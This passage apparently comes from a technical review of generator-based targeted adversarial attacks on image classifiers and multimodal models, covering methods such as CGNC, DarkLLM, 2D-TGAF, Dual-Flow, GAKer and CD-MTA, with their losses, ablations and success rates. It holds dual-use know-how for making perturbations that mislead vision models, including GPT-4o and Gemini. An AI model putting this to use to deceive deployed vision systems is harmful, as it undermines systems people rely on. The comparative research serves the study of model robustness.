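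In the rerun, C-GSP scores 45.3% and 36.0% on the disputed victims, which supports the lower figures. The two groups may also have tested different copies of these networks or prepared the images differently. In Yang and colleagues' results, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 are about equally easy to attack, with C-GSP scoring 66.9% and 66.6%, and CD-AP 57.6% and 60.1%. In the later experiments, CGNC scores 59.4% on Inception-v4 but 48.1% on Inception-ResNet-v2, and Dual-Flow scores 77.2% and 66.8%. If Inception-ResNet-v2 was harder to attack in those experiments, comparing CGNC's score on it with C-GSP's original score would be unfair.

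On the other hand, the rerun may understate C-GSP's performance. C-GSP's white-box success on Inception-v3 was 84.3% in the rerun, compared with 93.4% in the original paper. The new test images are unlikely to explain the drop, because CGNC's white-box success hardly changed between the two image sets, from 96.0% to 96.6%. The C-GSP generator in the rerun was probably weaker than Yang and colleagues' original.

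The DenseNet row has a different problem, which is that Fang and colleagues list Yang and colleagues' DenseNet-201 figures under DenseNet-121. In the rerun, C-GSP reaches 57.3% on DenseNet-121, so the copied 46.4% understates its performance on that network. The abstract's headline gain of 21.46 points "from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121" subtracts C-GSP's score on DenseNet-201 from CGNC's score on DenseNet-121. The mismatch matters little, because CGNC leads by 18.5 points when both figures are for DenseNet-201 and by 24.1 points in the rerun on DenseNet-121.

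When the disputed victims and DenseNet are excluded, CGNC leads by an average of 6.6 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 17.9 with ResNet-152. In the rerun, the leads are 9.77 and 19.66 points. CGNC is very probably the better generator on eight classes. Its lead is large with ResNet-152, but with Inception-v3 it could be between about 2 and 10 points.

CGNC also outperforms C-GSP at smaller perturbation budgets. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, CGNC succeeds 21.5% of the time at ε = 8 and 46.3% at ε = 12, compared with 15.5% and 32.1% for C-GSP. At ε = 16, CGNC reaches 63.4% and C-GSP 45.9%. Halving the budget from 16 to 8 therefore lowers CGNC's success rate on this victim by about two-thirds.

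Fang and colleagues also trained both generators on parts of ImageNet, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate:

| Share of training images | C-GSP | CGNC | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 25.7% | 37.9% | 12.2 points |
| One half | 29.0% | 45.8% | 16.8 points |
| Three quarters | 38.2% | 51.2% | 13.0 points |
| All | 40.5% | 58.4% | 17.9 points |

With a quarter of the training images, CGNC does about as well as C-GSP does with three quarters. But CGNC's lead over C-GSP is smallest when images are scarce, and it should be largest there if text made up for missing images. The full-data figure for C-GSP includes the two disputed results; the original figures would reduce CGNC's full-data lead to 11.4 points and leave no clear trend. Either way, there is little evidence here that text substitutes for training images.

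CGNC keeps its lead when each generator covers 200 classes, and further training toward one class raises its success on that class.

### The wording of the prompt

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase "a photo of a {class}" may limit transfer, because it ties the description to the statistical features of photographs. They expect this to matter most for stylised images. They suggest averaging the embeddings of several phrases from a list of eighty templates recommended for CLIP, such as "a sculpture of a {class}". They also suggest prompt learning, which replaces hand-written words with vectors optimised for a related task, such as classification. They did not test either idea, or any other wording, so CGNC's sensitivity to the phrase is unknown.

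*Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Yang and colleagues, 2024), from a different group than C-GSP, uses prompt learning to train an attack generator. However, its text describes the class the photograph already belongs to, so it doesn't show how best to describe a target.

Ambiguous class names can also lower the success rate. ImageNet has two "crane" classes, and if the program uses just "crane" for both, CLIP returns the same embedding and the generator produces the same perturbations. The victim model can assign each altered photograph to only one of the classes, so the average success rate across the two can't exceed 50%. Once someone notices the problem, a more specific name, such as "construction crane", fixes it.

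### Instructions in place of class names

With a fixed template, an attacker can name a class but not describe a scene. *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model so that the attacker can write an instruction, such as making a vision-language model identify an image as a given caption. The language model, which has one or two billion parameters, outputs a sentence containing a special control token. A two-layer network then converts the model's internal vector at that token into the condition.

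DarkLLM's generator starts from a 3 × 3 grid of random vectors instead of the photograph, and enlarges the grid through a series of blocks to the size of an image. Each block includes cross-attention, with queries from the grid and a single key and value from the instruction. As in CGNC, a single key always receives a weight of 1, so every position gets the same information about the target. The spatial variation must come from the grid's random starting values and the self-attention layers. The attacker can add the resulting perturbation to any photograph.

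The surrogate is different too. CGNC uses CLIP only to describe the target and attacks an ImageNet classifier. DarkLLM trains its targeted attack against CLIP's image encoders, and *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) likewise uses CLIP as the surrogate. DarkLLM's training pairs come from COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. The caption goes into the instruction, while the loss compares the altered image with the photograph that the caption describes:

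$$L = 1-\cos\big(H(x+\delta),\,H(x_{\mathrm{target}})\big)$$

Here H is a CLIP image encoder. Words select the target, but a picture shows the generator what to aim for.

Sun, Wang and colleagues tested the attack on six multimodal models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, by asking them to caption the altered images. At ε = 16, the version with the larger language model succeeded 63.3% of the time on average, with a range of 58.6% to 67.7% across the six models. The version with the smaller language model averaged 57.7%. The paper describes the improvement as consistent, but on GPT-4.1 the larger version had a lower success rate than the smaller one (64.6% versus 67.6%). AnyAttack, an earlier generator-based method, averaged 53.0% in its best variant. M-Attack, which optimises every image separately, averaged 78.5%.

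These rates are not comparable with CGNC's, because a caption can match a target loosely, while a classifier must choose one of 1,000 classes. The average similarity between the models' captions and the target was only 0.23 to 0.29 for the larger version, compared with 0.29 to 0.51 for M-Attack. DarkLLM's targeted tests include no ImageNet classifiers, so they don't show whether text works better than labels against them. They do show that text can describe targets that labels can't, since no fixed list of indices could cover every caption an attacker might write.

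*SGHA-Attack* (2026) represents the target phrase with several pictures. An image-generation model draws many pictures of the phrase, and the attack keeps those that the surrogate scores as most similar to it. The attack then moves the altered photograph toward a weighted mixture of these pictures. The method optimises each photograph separately, so it is not a conditional generator. Its reason for using several pictures also applies to conditional generators, because several pictures cover more of the ways the target can look than one does.

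## Using image-generation models to supply the target's appearance

A label or a phrase reaches the generator as a list of numbers with no height or width, so the generator has to work out the target's shape from the surrogate's feedback. In 2025, two groups blamed this arrangement for weak transfer. Liu and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional vector loses the visual detail of the class, and the generator overfits to whatever features the surrogate relies on. In *Dual-Flow*, Chen, Sun and colleagues argue that one generator has limited capacity to serve several classes. Both groups turned to a pretrained diffusion model, which has already learned from captioned pictures what many things look like.

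A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from images. During training, a program adds random noise to images, from a trace to enough to hide everything recognisable, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, while a text prompt steers the result. Stable Diffusion, the model both groups use, works on compressed images called latents. An encoder compresses an image of 512 × 512 pixels (786,432 numbers) into a latent of size 4 × 64 × 64 (16,384 numbers), and a decoder turns a latent back into an image. Each position in the 64 × 64 grid corresponds to a patch of the image, so a latent describes layout as well as content.

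### A latent as the condition

Liu and colleagues call their generator 2D-TGAF, for 2D Tensor-Guided Adversarial Fusion, which they shortened to TGAF in the version published in 2026. It works as follows:

1. Stable Diffusion 2 receives a prompt with the name and a description of the target class, and produces a 4 × 64 × 64 latent. The program doesn't decode this into a picture.
2. Three convolutional layers encode the photograph, which shrinks its height and width to a quarter. A convolution and a pooling step resize the latent to the same grid.
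3. The program stacks the latent onto the photograph's features, and a 1 × 1 convolution mixes the channels at each position.
4. An attention module lets positions in the photograph draw on one another and then on the latent.
5. A decoder produces the raw output u, and the perturbation is ε·tanh(u), as in C-GSP.

In the fourth step, the latent supplies one key for each grid position, or 3,136 keys for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. One part of the photograph can therefore draw on a barometer's pointer and another on its rim. CGNC's cross-attention could not do this because it has only one key.

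Liu and colleagues run Stable Diffusion only once per class, before training, and save the latents to disk. An attack then takes one pass through the generator. Every attack toward a given class, such as "barometer", uses the same stored latent, regardless of the photograph.

The other new component is a mask, applied during training, that divides the perturbation into a 3 × 3 grid of blocks of varying sizes and sets two random blocks to zero. If the generator puts all the barometer's features in one corner, the loss will be high whenever the mask covers that corner, so the generator learns to spread the target's features over the image. The idea resembles Zeng and colleagues' single-image attack, which places the target in many blocks at once.

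### Feature quality and quantity

Liu and colleagues designed these parts around two properties of a perturbation. Feature quality is how completely the perturbation shows the target's details, and feature quantity is how much of the image the target's features cover.

They illustrate both properties with ResNet-152. When they hid the buttons in a photograph of a trench coat, the classifier's probability for "trench coat" fell from 1.0 to 0.15, and "lab coat" rose to 0.80. When they pasted sea lions into the photograph, the probability of "sea lion" was 0.87 with fewer animals and 0.99 with more. These demonstrations use one photograph and change visible objects rather than adding faint perturbations.

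A larger test used 1,000 images. Liu and colleagues measured feature quality as the cosine similarity between the features of each perturbation and the average features of real photographs of the target. 2D-TGAF scored 0.67, while C-GSP and CGNC scored between 0.61 and 0.63. They measured feature quantity with Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that drive a classification. In the paper's examples, the perturbations from C-GSP and CGNC lack the barometer's pointer and scale markings, and the figs they produce gather at the edges of the image. Better features accompanied better transfer, but the three generators differ in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the features cause.

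### What each part of 2D-TGAF contributes

On the eight-class test, 2D-TGAF's average success rate over six convolutional victims was 68.9% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 64.3% with ResNet-152. CGNC averaged 52.8% and 58.4%. Liu and colleagues also removed or changed individual parts. The averages below are for ResNet-152 and the same six victims:

| Version of 2D-TGAF | Average |
|---|---|
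| Complete | 64.3% |
| CLIP vector instead of the latent | 59.9% |
| No mask | 60.0% |
| No convolution-based fusion | 61.6% |
| No attention-based fusion | 52.2% |
| Mask hides 2 of 4 blocks | 56.9% |
| Mask hides 2 of 16 blocks | 63.5% |

The second row is the most direct test of whether a vector carries too little information. Replacing the latent with CLIP's vector, in an otherwise unchanged network, lowers success by 4.3 points with ResNet-152 and by 6.3 points with Inception-v3. This moderately supports Liu and colleagues' argument, but Stable Diffusion's prompt includes a description of the class, while CGNC's phrase contains only the name, so some of the latent's advantage may come from the extra words. Liu and colleagues also don't try a fixed random grid for each class, which would show whether the latent's content matters or only its shape.

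How the latent enters the network matters more than whether it is there. Without attention-based fusion, 2D-TGAF scores 6 points below CGNC, even though it still receives the latent. With ResNet-152, the mask matters about as much as the latent. With Inception-v3, replacing the mask with the one CGNC uses for fine-tuning lowers success by 9.2 points, more than replacing the latent does. However, hiding half the blocks gives a worse result than hiding none.

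2D-TGAF's better transfer comes with slightly lower image quality. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, structural similarity to the original photograph (1 means identical) is 0.801 for 2D-TGAF and 0.814 for CGNC.

### Dual-Flow: out toward noise and back toward the target

2D-TGAF uses a diffusion model to describe the target and a small network to carry out the attack. Dual-Flow carries out the attack with a diffusion model, moving the photograph partway toward noise and then bringing it back as an image that looks more like the target.

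A diffusion model can make this trip without any random noise. At each noise level t, where 0 is a clean image, the network outputs a velocity v, which gives the direction and speed at which the image changes as t increases. Following the velocity in small steps leads to a noisier image, and following it backwards leads to a cleaner one. Such a path is the solution of an ordinary differential equation, or ODE. With steps of size δ, Dual-Flow's two flows are

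$$\text{out:}\quad x_{t+\delta}=x_t+v_\phi(x_t,t,\varnothing)\,\delta\qquad\qquad \text{back:}\quad x_{t-\delta}=x_t-v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\,\delta$$

The outward flow v_φ is the original Stable Diffusion model with an empty prompt (∅), and training never changes it. The return flow v_θ is a tuned copy that receives the target class c as the phrase "a photo of a {class}", encoded by CLIP. Chen and colleagues stop the outward flow at t = 0.25 and take six steps each way, so the step size δ is about 0.042. They then clip every pixel to within ε of its original value.

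With the original weights and an empty prompt, the return flow would roughly retrace the outward path and restore the photograph. The target phrase and the tuning make it produce a different image. Before clipping, this image keeps the photograph's layout and colours but looks much more like the target class.

Chen and colleagues tune the return flow with LoRA, a method that leaves a network's large weight matrices fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices to each. They use a rank of 16, so a layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs has 40,960 trainable numbers instead of 1.6 million. Hugging Face's *LoRA Weights for Dual-Flow* lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base model. For each surrogate, it offers multi-target weights and weights fine-tuned further for each of eight classes. All of these come in two versions, an old one that reproduces the paper's results and a new one.

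### Cascading training

Training has to improve six return steps whose starting points keep changing as the network learns. For each photograph, the program draws a target class and runs the six outward steps. It then trains the network at each return step in turn. At noise level t, it computes the velocity once and uses it in two ways. Multiplying the velocity by δ gives the next point on the path. Multiplying it by t gives an estimate of where the path would end if the velocity stayed constant:

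$$\hat{x}_0=\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\big(x_t-v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\,t\big)$$

The surrogate classifies this estimate, and the program updates the LoRA weights to reduce the cross-entropy toward c. For example, if the velocity for one entry is 0.6 at t = 0.25, the entry moves by 0.025 on the path and by 0.15 in the estimate. The next step starts from the new point on the path, with the updated weights.

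The network therefore trains on images altered by its own earlier steps, the kind it has to process during an attack. Chen and colleagues call this Cascading Distribution Shift Training. They prove that an update at one noise level does not increase the loss at the next if the steps are small enough and the functions are smooth. Inputs at neighbouring levels are almost the same, so a change that helps at one should help at the other. The proof doesn't establish whether a step of 0.042 is small enough, and it covers only the surrogate's loss.

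They also prove that a suitable flow exists. Let j(x) be the logarithm of the surrogate's probability for the target. If every image x moves with velocity α(x)∇j(x), where α is never negative and falls to zero at the edge of the budget, then

$$\frac{dj}{dt}=\alpha(x)\,\|\nabla j(x)\|^2\ge 0$$

so the surrogate's probability for the target never falls and the image stays within the budget. But this is gradient ascent in continuous time, and it gives no reason to expect success on a victim.

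Clipping prevents training from learning anything at pixels that have gone past the budget, so Yang and colleagues replaced it with tanh. Chen and colleagues consider this effect of clipping useful, because only changes that survive clipping then affect the weights. As an alternative to clipping, they tested a penalty for straying from the original flow's path, which lowered average success from 70.76% to 56.10% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

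### Why Dual-Flow avoids random noise

Diffusion models often follow a stochastic differential equation, or SDE, which involves random noise as well as a velocity. Chen and colleagues built two versions of this kind. Cascading SDE adds random noise to reach t = 0.25 in one jump, then trains along the return path. Random SDE adds noise up to a randomly chosen level and trains from there, which is closer to how diffusion models normally train. For the attack itself, they tried both DDIM, a sampler that can run without fresh noise, and DDPM, which adds noise at each step. The results with ResNet-152 as the surrogate were:

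| Training | Sampler | White-box | Black-box average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading ODE (Dual-Flow) | ODE steps | 92.39% | 70.76% |
| Cascading SDE | DDPM | 74.58% | 46.04% |
| Cascading SDE | DDIM | 68.56% | 40.12% |
| Random SDE | DDIM | 55.39% | 33.00% |
| Random SDE | DDPM | 29.19% | 14.86% |

The noisy versions also do badly on the surrogate, so much of their disadvantage comes from failing to learn the attack rather than from poor transfer. Chen and colleagues attribute Random SDE's weakness to its training on noisy copies of ordinary photographs, because after the first return step of an attack, the image is no longer an ordinary photograph with noise. Their test of different step counts supports this explanation, since more return steps steadily improved Dual-Flow and Cascading SDE but quickly reduced Random SDE's success. They still think noise could help in a better design and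 suggest Schrödinger bridges, a method for learning random paths between two distributions.

### Scores on eight classes

Dual-Flow has the highest black-box average of the four generators with either surrogate:

| Generator | White-box, Inception-v3 | Black-box, Inception-v3 | White-box, ResNet-152 | Black-box, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGNC | 96.03% | 52.80% | 95.85% | 58.40% |
| 2D-TGAF with CLIP vector | 96.95% | 62.65% | 96.31% | 59.95% |
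| 2D-TGAF | 98.15% | 68.91% | 97.79% | 64.28% |
| Dual-Flow | 90.08% | 73.96% | 92.39% | 70.76% |

Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison with CGNC on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found nearly the same averages, 72.95% and 70.90% for Dual-Flow. But Dual-Flow doesn't lead on every victim. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, 2D-TGAF succeeds 70.6% of the time and Dual-Flow 67.1%.

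Of the four methods, Dual-Flow scores lowest on the surrogate and highest on other models. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the gap between its white-box and black-box scores is 16 points, compared with 29 for 2D-TGAF and 43 for CGNC. A smaller gap is expected if the diffusion model provides information about the target that doesn't come from the surrogate. Both diffusion-based methods also improve on CGNC more with Inception-v3 than with ResNet-152, and CGNC transfers less well from Inception-v3.

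Chen and colleagues also repeated the test of classifying stretched perturbations without the photographs. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average score for the target class over six victims was 72% for Dual-Flow's perturbations and 14% for CGNC's. For Dual-Flow's full images before clipping, the average was 94%. The return flow therefore produces something close to a picture of the target, and clipping to the budget then removes part of it. The drop from 94% to the final 73.96% is roughly the effect of clipping.

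### Condition, pretraining or repeated passes

The improvements over CGNC could have at least three causes: a richer condition, a larger pretrained network and several passes per image. Only the richer condition has an ablation that largely isolates its effect. In 2D-TGAF, the latent adds 4 to 6 points, and the rest of the method's lead comes from its fusion modules, its mask and other differences in training.

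Dual-Flow and CGNC use the same phrase and a CLIP text encoder, so a richer phrase can't explain Dual-Flow's lead. The phrase is probably more useful to Stable Diffusion than to CGNC's generator, because Stable Diffusion was already trained to turn text into pictures. Dual-Flow also beats 2D-TGAF by 5.1 and 6.5 points without a separate picture-like condition, which is evidence against the view that the one-dimensional description is the main obstacle.

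The small amount of attack training also suggests that Dual-Flow learned what its targets look like during pretraining. Chen and colleagues train it for 50,000 steps with batches of 8, or about 400,000 photographs if each step uses a new batch. Liu and colleagues train for ten passes over ImageNet, or about 12 million photographs counting repeats. Dual-Flow is a much larger network, and a thirtieth of the data would probably not be enough for it to learn what sea lions look like from the surrogate alone. This evidence is indirect. A direct test would train the same network from random weights, or run the return flow with the target phrase but no tuning to see how well ordinary image editing does. The published ablations include neither test.

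The step-count test shows that more return steps help a given Dual-Flow model, but not how well a model trained to return in one step would do. It is therefore also uncertain how much repeated passes contribute.

Using a diffusion model does not guarantee that an attack will transfer to other models. DiffAttack uses one to alter the latent of each image so that the change is hard to see. Wang and colleagues find that this emphasis on hiding the change makes the attack less successful across models, especially on convolutional networks.

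### Cost per image

For each image, C-GSP, CGNC and 2D-TGAF need one pass through a fairly small network. C-GSP's pass took about 15 milliseconds in Yang and colleagues' test. Dual-Flow needs twelve passes through Stable Diffusion's denoising network, plus one pass each through its encoder and decoder. The denoising network has about 860 million parameters, roughly 200 times as many as ESMA's ten-class generator. Dual-Flow therefore needs much more computation per image, although it still uses no gradients or surrogate during the attack.

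The outward trip doesn't depend on the target class, so an attacker who wants all eight versions of a photograph can run it once and reuse the result for every target. That takes 6 + 8 × 6 = 54 passes through the denoising network instead of 96.

Attacks that optimise each image through a diffusion model also need extra memory. *IDATA* (2026) describes the usual method, which adds a learnable change to a noisy latent and adjusts it by backpropagating through the denoising steps, so memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Dual-Flow computes gradients only during training, where each update can treat the current point on the path as fixed and backpropagate through a single velocity calculation.

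### Later diffusion and flow attacks

Several attacks from 2026 use flows but do not condition one trained network on many target classes. *AdvFM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) adds the adversarial signal to the velocity field instead of the pixels, and does not restrict the attack to a pixel budget. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a frozen flow network that works with the average velocity over the whole path, so one step replaces many. It takes a clean image and the vision network of a driving system as inputs, with no target class. Using average velocity in a similar way might reduce Dual-Flow's twelve passes to two and lower its success rate by an unknown amount.

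Large-scale pretraining is also possible without a diffusion sampler. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes a noise generator pretrained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. The generator's attacks transfer to five open-source vision-language models and four commercial systems. This suggests that pretraining can help without repeated denoising, but these targets differ too much from ImageNet classifiers to show how much of Dual-Flow's advantage comes from pretraining.

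## Describing the target by an example image

2D-TGAF and Dual-Flow both start from a class name and use a diffusion model to turn it into something visual. An attacker who has a photograph of the target can give the generator that photograph instead. The generator could then learn a single rule, copying the features of whatever picture it receives into the photograph under attack, rather than a separate pattern for each class. Because the rule is the same for every class, a new class would need only a new picture.

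Sun and colleagues built GAKer (Generalized Adversarial attacKER) on the idea of describing the target by an example image. An image can also show a target that the surrogate model has no label for. Without an image, the attacker has to find a substitute target. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, match the victim model's classes to related classes of the surrogate and attack toward those.

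A generator trained on example images may not learn a rule that works for new classes, because a rule that works only for images resembling the training classes would lower the training loss just as well.

### How GAKer injects a picture's features

GAKer's generator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image's feature map in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between stages of the same size. An attack works as follows:

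1. The surrogate, without its final classification layer, turns the target picture into a feature vector. For ResNet-50 this has 2,048 numbers. The surrogate's weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Two fully connected layers transform the vector.
3. For each residual block of the U-Net, another fully connected layer adjusts the vector's length to fit the block, and the program combines the result with the photograph's features.
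4. The U-Net outputs a whole image, and the program clips every pixel to within ε of the original.

GAKer's condition, like a label or a phrase, is a vector with no height or width, so it carries little information about the target image's layout.

The loss has two parts. Let F be the surrogate without its last layer, x the clean photograph, x′ the altered one and x_t the target picture. GAKer minimises

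$$L = D\big(F(x'),F(x_t)\big)+\alpha\,D\big(F(x'-x),F(x_t)\big),\qquad D(a,b)=1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

D is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The first part compares the altered photograph with the target picture. The second compares the perturbation alone with the target picture, so GAKer trains directly for a property that Yang and colleagues tested for only after training. Sun and colleagues tried five values of α from 0 to 1 and chose 0.5.

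Suppose F outputs only two numbers, and gives (3, 4) for the target picture and (4, 3) for the altered photograph. Their dot product is 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 and their cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If F gives (0, 5) for the perturbation alone, its distance from the target is 0.2, and the total loss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.14. Doubling the altered photograph's features to (8, 6) would leave the loss the same, because cosine distance depends only on the direction of the features.

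### Cosine distance and cross-entropy

Cosine distance compares the altered photograph's feature vector with the target picture's, so it doesn't require an index from a fixed list of classes, as cross-entropy does. Matching the target's features usually produces the right label too. The surrogate's last layer computes the logit of class i as w_i · f + b_i, where f is the feature vector and w_i and b_i are learned. If the altered photograph's features are s times the target picture's features f_t, with s positive, its logits are s(w_i · f_t) + b_i. Apart from the effect of the b_i terms, the classes keep the same order, so the surrogate gives both images the same label. This holds for every class the surrogate has learned, including those the generator never trained on.

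The two losses can disagree when the match is imperfect. Suppose the surrogate has two classes, "tabby" with weights (0.6, 0.8) and "tiger cat" with weights (0.8, 0.6), and no b terms. The target picture is the tabby at (3, 4):

| Features of the altered photograph | Cosine distance | Cross-entropy toward "tabby" | Surrogate's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.04 | 0.80 | Tiger cat |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 0.60 | Tabby |
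| (2, 5) | 0.03 | 0.44 | Tabby |

The first and third rows are almost equally close to the target picture, but only the third gets the right label. Cross-entropy rewards exaggerating the differences between a tabby and a tiger cat beyond what the picture shows, while cosine distance penalises this. Cosine distance also rewards copying features unrelated to the class, such as the sofa the tabby is lying on. Picture-conditioned training therefore uses a loss that works for any picture but is less precise about the label.

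GAKer differs from C-GSP in both its condition and its loss, and Sun and colleagues don't test the two changes separately. Training a generator that is conditioned on example images with cross-entropy instead would show how much the loss matters.

### Which pictures GAKer trains on

Most of Sun and colleagues' ablations concern the training data. They varied the number of known classes and always measured success on the same 10 known and 500 unseen classes. With 10 or 50 known classes, attacks toward unseen classes seldom worked, as one would expect if the generator can memorise a few patterns instead of learning to copy. With 500 known classes, white-box success on the unseen ones reached 49.45%, but they judged the improvement over 200 too small to justify the extra training. Adding classes also added target pictures, so the test can't separate the effect of more classes from the effect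 of more pictures.

They chose the 200 classes to be as different from one another as possible. They represented each class by the average of its images' features, then started from a random class and repeatedly added the class with the lowest average cosine similarity to those already chosen. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the victim, this raised success on known classes by 16.52 points over random selection. But the two methods select different known classes, and classes that differ more may simply be easier to target.

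The quality of the pictures matters too. Sun and colleagues trained three versions on 325 pictures per class, chosen for the lowest classification loss, for the highest, or at random. Low-loss pictures, which tend to show the object clearly, worked best. The researchers then tried between 1 and 1,300 pictures per class, and 325 gave the highest success. In their view, fewer pictures don't cover the ways a class can look, while more bring in blurred or partly hidden objects.

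### Why CD-MTA avoids the surrogate's final layers

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, agree with describing the target by a picture but object to how GAKer uses it. They argue that a classifier's last layers are specialised for the classes and dataset it was trained on, so a generator that matches features from those layers becomes tied to the same classes. Removing the classification layer does not solve this, because the layers just before it were trained to produce features for it. They also object that GAKer runs the target picture through a surrogate that has already learned the supposedly unseen class.

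The CD-MTA (Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack) generator has its own encoder, which trains with the rest of the network. The same three convolutional layers turn the photograph and the target image each into a 56 × 56 map with 256 channels. The surrogate is used only during training.

To combine the maps, CD-MTA uses SPADE, a normalisation method that keeps the layout of its second input:

$$z_s \leftarrow \gamma\,\frac{z_s-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}+\beta$$

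Here z_s is the photograph's feature map, and μ_s and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation over its channels at each position. Convolutions over the target picture's map produce γ and β, which have a separate value for every position and channel. If the photograph's channels at one position have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, a value of 6 normalises to 1. With a γ of 0.5 and a β of 3, it becomes 3.5. Where γ is 0, the target picture's β replaces the photograph's feature. Gonçalves and colleagues preferred SPADE to AdaIN, a related method, because SPADE preserves spatial information.

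After several such blocks, a decoder produces the perturbation. The program adds it to the photograph, smooths the sum with a Gaussian filter, and clips the result to the budget.

### Matching features position by position

CD-MTA's main loss is also a cosine distance, but it compares 14 × 14 feature maps from the middle of the surrogate, position by position. In ResNet-50, each map has 1,024 channels and a total of 200,704 numbers.

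Suppose a feature map has only two positions and records one feature, the curve of a teapot's spout. If the spout is on the left in the target picture, its map is (1, 0). If the spout is on the right in the altered photograph, its map is (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the maps is 0, so the loss is 1, even though both images contain the same feature. If the surrogate averaged over positions first, both maps would become 0.5 and the loss would be 0.

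Because of this strictness, earlier targeted attacks avoided comparing an altered image with a single target picture. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, objects sit in different places in different pictures, so those attacks compared averages and other summary statistics, or trained a second network to judge the match. CD-MTA's generator receives the target picture with its layout intact, so it can put the spout where the loss requires it. But a classifier would usually recognize a teapot in either place, so part of what the loss requires is unnecessary for the attack.

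The second loss is a feature reconstruction loss. It runs the altered photograph through the generator's own encoder, E, and compares the result with the target picture's features:

$$L_{fr}=1-\cos\big(E(x'),E(x_t)\big),\qquad L_{total}=10\,L_{feat}+L_{fr}$$

L_feat is the 14 × 14 loss. The altered photograph should look like the original to people while its features resemble the target's. Gonçalves and colleagues stop the gradient of L_fr from updating the encoder, because the encoder failed to learn otherwise. They attribute the failure to the encoder receiving altered photographs in one loss and clean ones in the other. Training the encoder on L_fr could also lower that loss without helping the attack, by making the encoder give every image the same features.

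### What CD-MTA's ablations show

Gonçalves and colleagues revised and retitled their paper in November 2025. The figures below are from the May 2025 version. They measure success toward the 800 unseen ImageNet classes, and the black-box averages cover eight victims:

| Surrogate | White-box, L_feat only | White-box, both losses | Black-box, L_feat only | Black-box, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
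| VGG-19 | 65.8% | 62.9% | 17.3% | 19.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 53.1% | 52.7% | 28.3% | 28.6% |

With L_fr alone, success was below 1% on every model, so the generator can't learn the attack without the surrogate. Adding L_fr to L_feat helps a little on average. Most of the gain with ResNet-50 comes from two transformer victims, DeiT (7.9% to 15.1%) and ViT (4.1% to 8.9%). Gonçalves and colleagues infer that L_fr makes the generator less dependent on its surrogate. The small drops in white-box success with VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 fit that explanation, but ResNet-50 has the largest black-box gain and no white-box drop. The effect is usually small on other datasets too, though it reaches 9.5 points against one classifier of car models.

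The layer ablation is more relevant to the dispute with GAKer. Gonçalves and colleagues trained CD-MTA against each block of ResNet-50. Blocks with a 14 × 14 grid gave the best transfer, with no significant difference among them. Earlier blocks did worse, probably because their features don't yet distinguish objects well. The 7 × 7 blocks and the logits also did worse, which supports the claim that the last layers are too specialised. However, CD-MTA's generator was designed to preserve layout, so late layers, which contain little layout information, may be a poor match for this generator in particular.

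Two earlier methods train on labels and middle-layer features together. *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, 2023) argues that middle-layer features transfer well between networks but are not enough by themselves to trigger the target label. *AIM* (2025) uses one loss on the logits and another on middle-layer features. CD-MTA shows that middle-layer features can trigger the target label without a loss on the logits. But it fails on more than a third of white-box attempts with every surrogate, so matching the features as closely as the budget allows often doesn't produce the label even on the surrogate.

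CD-MTA takes less time to train than GAKer. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and one consumer graphics card, Gonçalves and colleagues measured 72.5 hours for CD-MTA's 50 passes over the data and 205 hours for GAKer's 20. They raised CD-MTA's success on unseen ImageNet classes by about 10 points by training against three surrogates at once, and they say GAKer can't practically be trained this way because its generator depends on one surrogate's features. That claim seems too strong, because a generator conditioned on one network's features can still be trained with a loss that includes other networks, as in AnyAttack.

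### AnyAttack: training without classes

GAKer and CD-MTA never give the generator a label, but both use labels to organise their training. Both take target pictures from the same 200 classes and use classification loss to choose the clearest ones. CD-MTA also pairs each photograph with a target from a different class. CD-MTA's code, which tgoncalv published as *Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA)*, names this set of classes after GAKer in its default settings.

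Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, removed the classes. They pretrained their generator on LAION-400M, using only the images. CLIP's image encoder, whose weights stay fixed, turns a target picture into a vector of 512 numbers, and a decoder turns that vector into a perturbation. They add the perturbation to an unrelated photograph and train the decoder to make CLIP's vector for the result resemble its vector for the target picture.

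For a batch of n target pictures with CLIP vectors z_i, and altered photographs with vectors z_i^adv, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i^{adv}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j^{adv}/\tau)}$$

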